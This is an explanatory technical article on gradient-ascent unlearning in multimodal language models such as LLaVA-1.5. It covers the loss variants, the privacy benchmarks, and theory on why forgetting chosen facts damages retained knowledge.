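# Gradient-ascent unlearning in multimodal language models and its side effects on retained knowledge

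## How gradient ascent is applied to a model such as LLaVA

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen parts of what it learned and keeps the rest. Gradient ascent is the simplest way to attempt this. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to lower its prediction error on a set of examples, whereas gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the error on the examples to be forgotten. Researchers first used it on classifiers and text-only language models. Since 2024 they have also applied it to multimodal models, which here means language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. LLaVA, an openly published model of this kind, is a standard choice for these experiments, usually in its 2023 version, LLaVA-1.5.

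It is fairly easy to make a model stop giving a particular answer, but harder to determine what else it loses in the process and whether that loss differs when the unlearning examples contain pictures.

### Why anyone removes facts, and why retraining is seldom practical

Privacy law is the most common motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act establish a right to be forgotten, which requires applications to support deleting information in training samples when a user requests it (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024). In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues describe the typical claimant as a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Such a person appears so rarely in the training data that removal might leave the rest of the model intact, which nobody would expect for a former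 president or a pop star. Yao, Xu and Liu give other motives in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), namely harmful replies, copyrighted text, false facts and policies that change after training. Images make the problem harder because a face can lead to the same private details as a name. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues warn in *CLEAR* (2024) that information may persist in one modality after it is removed from the other.

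The cleanest remedy is to delete the offending examples and retrain from the start. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) reports that LLaVA-1.5's two training stages take about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, but those stages start from a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model. Removing a fact that the language model learned from web text would also require repeating its pretraining, and doing so again for each later request.

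Retraining is still used as a standard for judging unlearning. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines success as producing a model whose weights and outputs follow nearly the same distribution as those of a model trained without the unwanted examples. Yao and colleagues reject that standard for language models. They want output that deviates as far as possible from the unwanted text, and they accept nonsense strings as a result. A string of blanks in response to a private person's photo would therefore meet their standard but fail the retraining standard, because a retrained model would have produced a fluent sentence, probably a wrong guess. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two, requiring the model to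 stop giving the correct answer, keep its output unchanged on everything else, and stay coherent even on the questions it should no longer be able to answer.

### What LLaVA-1.5 does with a picture and a question

LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. The first is an image encoder, a version of CLIP, which is a network trained to match images with captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists the exact variant, which divides images of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder's 24 layers turn each square into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving the 576 vectors per image that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes.

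The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and meaning. A small network called the projector converts them into vectors the language model can use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. The projector's output vectors have the same length as the language model's word vectors (5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version) and occupy positions in the input sequence as word vectors do.

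The language model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It receives the 576 image vectors and the question's vectors, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

Training uses those probabilities. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the correct answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The loss on one example is

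$$\ell(I,x,y;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

At every position, the model is given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones, and the loss measures how improbable the next correct token is under the model. The loss is computed only on the answer tokens, though the predictions also depend on the image and the question. For a text-only example, $I$ is omitted. Some papers include the factor $1/n$, but Cai and colleagues leave it out, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

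### The update, with one example

Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the loss gradient from the weights. Gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(I,x,y;\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With no other loss beside it, this is plain gradient ascent.

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark of invented people. One of them, Lena Forsberg, has a computer-generated face, a birthplace in Stockholm, a home in Oslo and a cat named Saffron. An unlearning example might consist of her photo, the question "Who is this?" and the answer "This is Lena Forsberg". If, for simplicity, each of the four words is one token and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the loss is $-\ln 0.95$, about 0.05, and the whole answer has a probability of 0.95⁴, about 81%.

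The computer now calculates, for every trainable weight, which direction of change would make these four words less probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After some repetitions, each word might have a probability of 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.69 and lowers the probability of the whole answer to about 6%. At 0.01 per word, the loss is 4.6 and the model almost never produces the sentence. Nothing in the formula stops the process there, because the loss has no upper limit. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) connects this with gradient ascent's failure to converge.

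The update lowers the probability of the given words without specifying what should replace them. The probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one, so the lost probability could go to another name, to "I don't know" or to a punctuation mark. Yao and colleagues count not having to specify a replacement as an advantage for developers who have only bad examples to train on. The update also has no separate term for the image. Cai and colleagues point out that the loss has the same form as in a text-only model, with the image as an additional part of the input.

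It is hard to tell from the loss alone when to stop gradient ascent. Yao and colleagues used it to make OPT-1.3B, a small text-only model, unlearn harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on those replies had passed 60, which is extremely high, but the model still produced harmful text. It stopped doing so only after about 1,000 batches, when its replies to harmful prompts had become nonsense or whitespace. By then, its replies to ordinary questions were also nonsense.

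### Four losses in one notation

Most experiments compare plain gradient ascent with three relatives. Let $F$ be the forget set, the examples whose content the model should lose, and $R$ the retain set, examples named in advance whose content it should keep. Write $L_F(\theta)$ and $L_R(\theta)$ for the average of $\ell$ over each set, and $\theta_0$ for the weights before unlearning. The computer minimises one of the following:

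$$\text{Gradient ascent:}\quad -L_F(\theta)$$

$$\text{Gradient difference:}\quad -L_F(\theta) + \lambda\, L_R(\theta)$$

$$\text{KL minimisation:}\quad -L_F(\theta) + \operatorname*{mean}_{R}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

$$\text{NPO:}\quad \frac{2}{\beta}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{F}\ \log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

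Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. Maini and colleagues give the two parts equal weight, while Dontsov and colleagues write the formula with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), treats gradient ascent, gradient difference and ordinary training as different weightings of the same objective. Putting all the weight on the forget set gives plain gradient ascent, equal weights give the usual gradient difference, and putting all the weight on the retain set gives ordinary training.

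KL minimisation uses the original model's behaviour as the training target on the retained examples, in place of the correct answers used by gradient difference. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The two distributions are the current and original models' next-token probabilities, and the divergence is averaged over positions in the retained examples. The current model is therefore trained to match the original even where the original was wrong or unsure. KL minimisation also requires more computation than gradient difference, because the original model must process the retained examples too.

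Neither method necessarily covers the whole retain set. *TOFU*, a text-only benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, requires computation to grow only with the size of the forget set, so each forget example is paired with one randomly drawn retain example. Forgetting 10 authors therefore uses 200 retain questions per pass. Over the five passes that Maini and colleagues ran, each method uses at most 1,000 of the 3,800 questions it should protect.

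Zhang and colleagues derived an alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only the rejected answers. Its loss depends on the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. As the parameter $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

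NPO's effect depends on the reference model, and papers choose different ones. Zhang and colleagues use the model as it was before unlearning, so the push to lower an answer's likelihood starts to weaken as soon as the answer becomes less likely than it was. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a reference model trained on the entire dataset. Liu, Dou and colleagues instead fine-tune the reference model on the retain set alone. The push then stays strong until the answer is about as unlikely as it would be for a model that never learned it, which is a more sensible place to stop. However, this requires training a model without the data to be forgotten, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Doing so is feasible with a few hundred invented profiles but unrealistic for a real deletion request.

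The four methods also differ in the data they need. Plain gradient ascent and NPO with its original reference need only the forget set, while the other two also need retained examples. Cai and colleagues prohibit the use of retained examples because, they argue, a developer facing a real request may have only the model and the items to delete.

### Which weights move

The formulas are written for all the model's weights, but few experiments change all of them. Even when first training LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed throughout. They trained only the projector in the first stage, then the projector and the language model in the second.

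Unlearning experiments usually reduce the number of trained parameters further with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. LoRA replaces a large weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with only a small fraction as many entries as $W$. Liu, Dou and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5-7B this way, in batches of four examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Cai and colleagues follow their set-up. Experiments commonly add the matrices only to the language model and keep the encoder and projector fixed, but the projector can also be trained. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* updates it along with LoRA matrices on the language model during ordinary fine-tuning.

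When the encoder and projector are fixed, Lena Forsberg's photo yields the same 576 vectors before and after unlearning. The vectors still contain whatever distinguished her face from other faces, and only the language model's response to them has changed. This unlearning is "multimodal" because its examples contain a picture, but it alters the same part of the model as text-only unlearning. Unlearning with pictures may well damage the model's text-only knowledge, and text-only unlearning may well damage its answers about pictures. The general formula for image-and-text models in Sarwar and colleagues' survey instead updates the vision encoder and the parts that join vision to language, and leaves out the text encoder.

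### Forget set, retain set and held-out data

Most benchmarks use invented facts so that it's clear exactly where the model learned them. Researchers write profiles of fictional people, fine-tune a model on all of them, unlearn a few, and test what remains. The tests need to cover both the fine-tuned knowledge the model just acquired from these profiles and the pretrained knowledge it already had from its original training. They also need held-out data, which wasn't used in the unlearning run. This data comes in three kinds: new images or wordings of the same subjects, other people, and general benchmarks.

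| | TOFU (text only) | MLLMU-Bench | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 1, 5 or 10% of 200 invented authors | 5, 10 or 15% of 500 invented people | 1, 5 or 10% of TOFU's authors, with faces added |
| Retain set | the other authors | the other invented people | the other authors |
| Held out: same subjects, new form | no separate set | new poses of the faces, reworded or new questions | no separate set |
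| Held out: other people | real authors | 153 celebrities | 150 celebrity faces |
| Held out: general benchmarks | world facts | MMMU and LLaVA-Bench | everyday visual questions |

Testing with new poses and wordings shows whether the model has lost the fact itself or only the ability to answer one form of the question. Questions about celebrities show whether the damage has spread from invented people to what the model learned about real people in pretraining. General benchmarks such as MMMU, a collection of college-level problems with pictures, show whether the model can still reason.

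Gradient difference and KL minimisation train on the retain set during unlearning, so a good score on it may reflect rehearsal and is weak evidence that the model still knows about people outside the set. Plain gradient ascent does not train on it, so retain scores in the same results table can measure different things for different methods.

Liu, Dou and colleagues wrote 14 questions for each profile. Seven are image questions, which include a picture of the person, and seven are text-only questions. Researchers can therefore apply unlearning with one type and test the model with the other.

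### The usual scores

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Higher is better on the retain set, but the right target on the forget set is less obvious. Liu, Dou and colleagues describe the ideal as behaviour indistinguishable from random guessing. Cai and colleagues compare against LLaVA before it was trained on the profiles, when it scored 25.2% on the forget questions of their 10% task. But many papers, including *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), treat lower scores as always better. A model that scores well below chance is avoiding the right answer, so it must still retain some trace of that answer.

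ROUGE-L compares a written answer with the correct one. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer (recall) or of the model's answer (precision). Some papers report recall and others a combination of the two. Because ROUGE-L measures only overlap in wording, a false answer can score high. In an example from MLLMU-Bench's grading instructions, the model writes "Luca Targale was born in Rimini, Italy" when the correct city is Florence. Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.86. Liu, Dou and colleagues therefore add a factuality score from 1 to 10, assigned by the language model GPT-4o, and the Rimini answer gets a 1.

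The fill-in-the-blank (cloze) test checks for memorised details. The model receives a person's name and a sentence with a gap, and its answer counts only if it matches the profile exactly. Liu, Dou and colleagues observed that models usually failed to follow the instruction to fill the gap after unlearning, so a score of zero may mean either that the fact is gone or that the model can no longer do the exercise.

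*TOFU* and *CLEAR* evaluate the model's probabilities as well as its finished answers. Their truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one, which can reveal a fact the model retains but no longer writes out. *CLEAR* takes the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L, the probability of the correct answer and a rescaled truth ratio to get one score per dataset, so a value near zero on any of them makes the whole score low. Both benchmarks also compute a "forget quality", which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model trained only on the retain set.

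### Where the method came from

Yao and colleagues credit gradient ascent as an unlearning technique to Thudi and colleagues (2022), whose work they place in the literature on classifiers. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models at about the same time, raising the loss on particular passages of text to protect privacy. In 2023 Yao and colleagues used it to unlearn harmful replies, copyrighted text and false claims. In early 2024 Maini and colleagues presented gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation as baselines, called all of them weak, and offered them as a starting point for better methods. Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO a few months later.

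Gradient ascent was first applied to multimodal language models in the same year. Dontsov and colleagues name three examples: EFUF, which aims to reduce hallucinations; Single Image Unlearning, which targets visual concepts; and a study by Chakraborty and colleagues on unlearning harmful content. MLLMU-Bench and *CLEAR* then introduced standard tests for the privacy problem and adopted the text-only losses almost unchanged. Both the benchmarks and the losses are still in use. *CUSE* (October 2026) evaluates on MLLMU-Bench's four sets and adds a newer benchmark for copyrighted visual concepts, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists gradient difference and its KL variant among widely used baselines.

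## Theory: why raising the loss on one fact harms others

Gradient ascent raises a loss computed only on the forget set, but each step changes the model's word probabilities and the weights that produce them. These changes can make a model that unlearns Lena Forsberg worse at describing other people. Most of the theory deals with logistic regression, small networks or text-only language models, and LLaVA-1.5 only partly meets its assumptions.

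### The push grows as the answer becomes less likely

A language model first gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_j$ into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For a target word $t$ with loss $-\log p_t$, the derivative of the loss is $p_t - 1$ with respect to the target's own logit and $p_j$ with respect to any other logit. Gradient ascent adds this derivative, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$:

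$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta(1-p_t), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq t).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, the target comes first, and a step at rate 1 moves the logits directly.

| Probabilities before | Change in logits | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.10, +0.08, +0.02 | 0.884, 0.094, 0.022 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | −0.90, +0.70, +0.20 | 0.024, 0.832, 0.144 |

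The push on the target is nine times stronger in the second row, although most of the forgetting has already happened. Ordinary training applies the same push with the opposite sign, so it fades as the model learns the word. Under ascent, the push rises towards the full learning rate and stays there, so every further step lowers the target's logit by nearly the same amount. Because the loss has no upper limit, ascent never reaches a point where the gradient vanishes.

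Zhang and colleagues proved that under gradient ascent in logistic regression, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. They assumed that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and that the examples have bounded length and lie nearly at right angles to one another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* adds that the gradient in logistic regression stays above a positive constant.

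However, the distance in the theorem is the change in the model's scores on the forget examples. The theorem establishes runaway forgetting but does not show whether other examples are harmed. In logistic regression, a retained example orthogonal to every forget example would keep its score no matter how long gradient ascent ran.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, explain the acceleration differently, attributing excessive unlearning mainly to an "inverse confidence" factor of $1/p$, which appears because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. At a probability of 0.01 the factor is 100. But the softmax offsets it: the derivative of $p_t$ with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, here 0.0099, so the product is 0.99. The push on each logit can therefore approach the learning rate but cannot exceed it. Any larger growth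 in the gradient must come from how strongly the logits respond to the weights.

The size of each weight's step also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained their language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. A gradient nine times larger therefore may not produce a step nine times larger.

### The squeezing effect

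In the second row of the table, the third word's logit rises but its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.144, because the second word's logit rises more. After ten steps from the first row's starting point, the target's probability falls to 0.009 and the third word's to 0.011, while the second word's rises to 0.980.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and lists machine unlearning among the settings that produce it. The analysis uses a simplified network whose final-layer inputs are free variables. In that setting, the effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely, so later steps that push down a forgotten answer distort the remaining probabilities more than the first few steps did.

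*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simpler account. If only the target's logit moves, the other words keep their relative proportions, and a word with probability $p_s$ ends up with $p_s/(1-p_t)$. In the three-word example, the second and third words would finish at 80% and 20%. That result holds only if the gaps between the other logits stay fixed, but the update above widens them because it raises each of those logits in proportion to its word's probability. Under both accounts, a close synonym of the forgotten word is likely to gain probability.

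In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on whole answers. They sampled varied responses to TOFU's forget questions from the original model, a small text-only Llama, and sorted them by probability into three groups. The most likely responses were closest in meaning to the answers the model was supposed to forget. Early in unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO made these responses more probable. The increase persisted under NPO but later disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down. After NPO, one model assigned a probability of only 0.06 to its original sentence about the language a fictional author writes in, but it still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

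Probability taken from the most likely word does not always go to the second most likely one. In *ReLearn* (2025), a Llama 2 model began with several plausible candidates for the next word. NPO moved the second candidate into first place, while gradient ascent also suppressed the other leading candidates, until random tokens took over. A Gemma model began with a single dominant word, whose probability then spread more evenly over random tokens. The three-word calculation is consistent with the Gemma result, since words that start out equal are pushed equally and none of them pulls ahead.

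The arithmetic cannot explain the later stage in Llama 2, when the new most likely word falls back, because nothing pushes that word down if the logits move freely. It also cannot explain why Li and colleagues' model, after gradient ascent, answered a question about someone's parents by repeating "always". Those failures require weights that are shared across many words and questions.

### Shared weights carry the change to other facts

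Let $g_F = \nabla L_F(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_R = \nabla L_R(\theta)$ the gradient on the retain set. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. Expanding the retain loss around $\theta$ gives

$$L_R(\theta + \eta g_F) - L_R(\theta) = \eta\, g_R^\top g_F + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_F^\top H_R\, g_F + \dots,$$

where $H_R$ contains the second derivatives of the retain loss. For a small step the first term dominates, so the retain loss changes by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients.

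Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradient of the forget loss is $g_F = (2, 1)$. If the gradient of the retain loss is $g_R = (1, 1)$, the inner product is 3 and one ascent step raises the retain loss by about 0.03. If $g_R = (1, -2)$, the inner product is zero and the retain loss stays roughly unchanged. If $g_R = (-1, 0)$, the inner product is $-2$ and the retain loss falls by about 0.02, so forgetting one fact slightly improves the model's performance on the other.

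If the forget and retain gradients have a positive inner product, ordinary training on the forget set would have lowered the retain loss. Gradient ascent reverses that update, so it raises the retain loss instead. The answer "This is Lena Forsberg" shares its first two words and its grammar with the correct answer about anyone else's photo, so we should expect some interference even between people who have nothing in common.

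The derivation assumes only a smooth loss and a small step. It also applies to held-out data, with the gradient on that data in place of $g_R$. It doesn't give the value of the inner product, which depends on the model and has to be measured.

Wang and colleagues measured this harm with the "G-effect", the inner product between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on the data being evaluated. Negative values indicate harm. They tracked it while a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned 5% of the author profiles in TOFU over about 60 steps. On the forget set, the G-effect fell from about zero to −350,000. It followed the same course at a similar scale on the data the model should have kept, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40. The effect was largest in the first third of the network's layers. Like the first-order formula, the G-effect omits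 curvature, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge would be laborious to include.

Curvature probably matters, because a model that has just finished training on the retain set is close to a minimum of the retain loss $L_R$. The gradient $g_R$ is nearly zero there, so the first-order harm is too. The second-order term remains, and it grows with the square of the distance the parameters move. The damage would therefore be small at first and grow faster as unlearning continues.

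It also shows a weakness in gradient difference. Adding retain training at weight $\lambda$ changes the first-order effect on the retain loss to $\eta(g_R^\top g_F - \lambda\lVert g_R\rVert^2)$. The protective term, $\lambda\lVert g_R\rVert^2$, is close to zero while $g_R$ is small and grows only after some damage has occurred. Li and colleagues note that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates in practice.

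Interference depends on the update direction. Wang and colleagues point out that if the forget gradient $g_F$ and the retain gradient $g_R$ differ in direction, some updates raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss. One such update follows $g_F$ with its component along $g_R$ removed. Computing this direction requires retained examples, and it protects only what those examples represent.

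Li and colleagues connect this argument to the squeezing effect with a formula. To first order, a step changes the log-probability of any candidate answer by $-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$. The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative of the loss at the logits, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the same weights control both the trained answer and the candidate, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The three-word example in effect sets $\mathcal{K}$ to the identity, so each logit moves independently. (Their theorem on gradient ascent gives $\mathcal{G}$ the sign for ordinary training; ascent requires the opposite sign.) The formula assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ stays nearly constant during training, which becomes doubtful once a model starts to collapse.

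Repeated deletion requests make the problem worse. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* considers a logistic model that unlearns two correlated datasets in turn. The second run changes the model more than it would have without the first, and the gap grows with the number of steps. This happens because the first run has already lowered the probabilities of the second dataset's answers, so the second run's updates start close to their maximum size.

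### Why ascent does not rewind training

People often describe gradient ascent as training in reverse, but even a single step fails to reverse exactly. If training moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta g(\theta_0)$, an ascent step from $\theta_1$ arrives at

$$\theta_1 + \eta g(\theta_1) = \theta_0 + \eta\,[\,g(\theta_1) - g(\theta_0)\,].$$

This equals $\theta_0$ only if the gradient is the same at both points. Over a whole training run the mismatch is large, because training took its biggest steps when the fact was new and the loss was high, while ascent starts after the model has learned the fact, when the gradient is close to zero.

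The current weights also don't record the order in which the model saw its data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), that order affected how fast models forgot and how much other knowledge they kept. Forgetting was generally slowest when the model had learned the forget set immediately before unlearning. Slower forgetting often went with better retention, though not reliably.

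*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) attributes the failure to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. If the forget set is chosen at random, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on any unseen data. For 1,000 forgotten examples, the paper's bound gives at most a 1.4% chance of a five-point difference in accuracy. Driving accuracy on the forget set well below accuracy on unseen data therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. This argument is weaker for arbitrary private facts, such as the name of Lena Forsberg's cat, because a retrained model could not guess them. But it still applies to the wording around those facts. A retrained model would still begin its answer with "This is", while gradient ascent makes those words less likely too.

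Their analysis of logistic regression includes a starker example. The model is trained on 1,000 examples and must forget 100 of them. One feature occurs in 100 of the retained examples and 5 of the forgotten ones. Removing the forget set raises the feature's frequency from 10.5% to 11.1%, so a retrained model relies on it slightly more. With a regularisation strength of 0.1, their closed-form solution gives the feature a weight of 0.585 before unlearning and 0.606 after retraining. Ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set lowers the weight to 0.407. Stopping early doesn't help, because the first step already lowers the weight when it should rise.

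They also ran plain ascent and the combined method on image classifiers, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The combined method worked in one favourable case, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining.

However, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a single ascent step of the right size can closely approximate retraining. Their proof covers linear models and two-layer networks with high-dimensional data, and it assumes that training has brought the model close to a maximum-margin solution. At such a solution the weights are a sum with one term per influential training example, so a well-chosen step can subtract the unwanted term. In high dimensions,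 unrelated examples also tend to lie nearly at right angles, which keeps their inner products small. The two results are compatible because ascent can work when examples hardly overlap and the correct step size is known, but can fail even in logistic regression when examples do overlap. A language model's answers share vocabulary and phrasing, so they look more like the overlapping case.

### What NPO's weighting factor changes

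NPO follows the same gradient as ascent but multiplies each example's contribution by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the current probability of the whole answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. If the reference is the model before unlearning, $W$ starts at 1 and falls towards zero. For the four-word answer "This is Lena Forsberg", with equal probabilities for all four words, it takes these values:

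| Probability of each word | Probability of the answer | $W$ at $\beta = 1$ | $W$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001% | 0.00000002 | 0.28 |

By the last row, the push has practically stopped at $\beta = 1$, but more than a quarter of it remains at $\beta = 0.1$. Plain ascent would still be pushing at almost full strength at that point.

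Under assumptions similar to those for ascent, Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO's distance from the starting model grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps moves plain ascent about ten times as far but adds only a roughly constant amount to NPO's distance. They tested this on a small classifier with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples. As unlearning continued, gradient ascent drifted further and further from the retrained model on the retained data, even with a retain loss added. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

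NPO's weighting factor $W$ doesn't remove interference. For a single forget example, an NPO step changes the retain loss by about $\eta W g_R^\top g_F$ and the forget loss by about $\eta W \lVert g_F\rVert^2$. $W$ cancels in the ratio of the two, so for the same increase in forget loss, NPO changes the retain loss as much as plain ascent would at the same weights. Unlike plain ascent, NPO stops raising the forget loss once the answer has become unlikely.

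With many forget examples, the factor can also change their relative contributions to the update, since each example has its own $W$. Wang and colleagues found that it tended to give more weight to examples that did little harm to other knowledge, which is an advantage over gradient ascent. However, those examples also contributed less to forgetting, and some harmful ones still received substantial weight. The G-effect on retained data remained negative, but was much smaller in magnitude than under gradient ascent.

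Their benchmark results agree with the theory. On TOFU, Llama 2's model utility (a combined score for retained and general knowledge) was 0.63 before unlearning. Forgetting 10% of the authors reduced it to zero with gradient ascent and to 0.51 with NPO, although both runs included a KL penalty on retained data.

### Fine-tuned and pretrained facts: Proposition 1

The arguments so far treat all facts alike, regardless of when the model learned them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEMMU, a benchmark for multimodal unlearning on which models forgot fine-tuned facts faster than pretrained ones. The paper also gives a formal reason to expect such a difference.

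Let $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measure how well the model answers questions about the facts it should forget, and let $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measure how well it answers questions about other concepts. Both could be the average log-probability of correct answers. Forgetting succeeds once the target score is at most a threshold $\tau$. The damage to retained knowledge is the resulting fall in the held-out score from its value at weights $\theta_0$.

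For fine-tuned knowledge, $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, which had not learned the target facts. Subtracting the whole fine-tuning update restores $\theta_0$, so forgetting succeeds at zero cost. This part of the proposition needs no further assumptions, but it is a weak guarantee. Restoring $\theta_0$ also deletes everything else the model learned in the same fine-tuning, including facts about the people in the retain set, and the cost does not include this deletion because it is measured relative to $\theta_0$. A developer who still has $\theta_0$ could get the same result by loading it. The existence of a zero-cost solution also does not imply that gradient ascent will find it.

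For pretrained knowledge, $\theta_0$ is the original model, which does know the target facts. Its target score exceeds the threshold by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau > 0$. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about the weights in a neighbourhood of $\theta_0$:

- **A1.** Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$.
- **A2.** The gradient of the held-out score at $\theta_0$ has length at most $\varepsilon_0$, because pretraining has left little room for easy improvement.
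- **A3.** For every displacement $\delta$, the held-out score lies below its straight-line approximation by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

They also require $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$. The proof then takes three steps.

First, the target score must fall by at least $\gamma$, so by A1 the weights must move a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \gamma/K$. Second, A2 allows the held-out score to improve by at most $\varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$ along the straight line, while A3 subtracts at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The cost is therefore at least

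$$\lVert\delta\rVert\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert - \varepsilon_0\right).$$

Third, the extra requirement makes the bracket positive at the minimum distance. Both factors grow with distance, so substituting $\lVert\delta\rVert = \gamma/K$ gives a lower bound for every successful solution in the neighbourhood:

$$\text{retention cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{K}\Big)^2 - \varepsilon_0\,\frac{\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0.$$

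Suppose $K = 10$, $\mu = 4$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$. The weights must move at least 0.2, and the extra requirement holds because 0.1 is less than 0.4. The held-out score must therefore drop by at least $0.08 - 0.02 = 0.06$. If the scores are average log-probabilities per word, then on geometric average the target words become about seven times less likely and the held-out words lose at least about 6% of their probability. Doubling the required forgetting to $\gamma = 4$ raises the minimum drop in the held-out score to 0.28. Doubling $K$ instead halves the required movement and lowers the minimum drop to 0.01. These constants are illustrative, and the proof gives no values for an actual model, so it shows that the held-out score must drop but not whether the drop would be noticeable.

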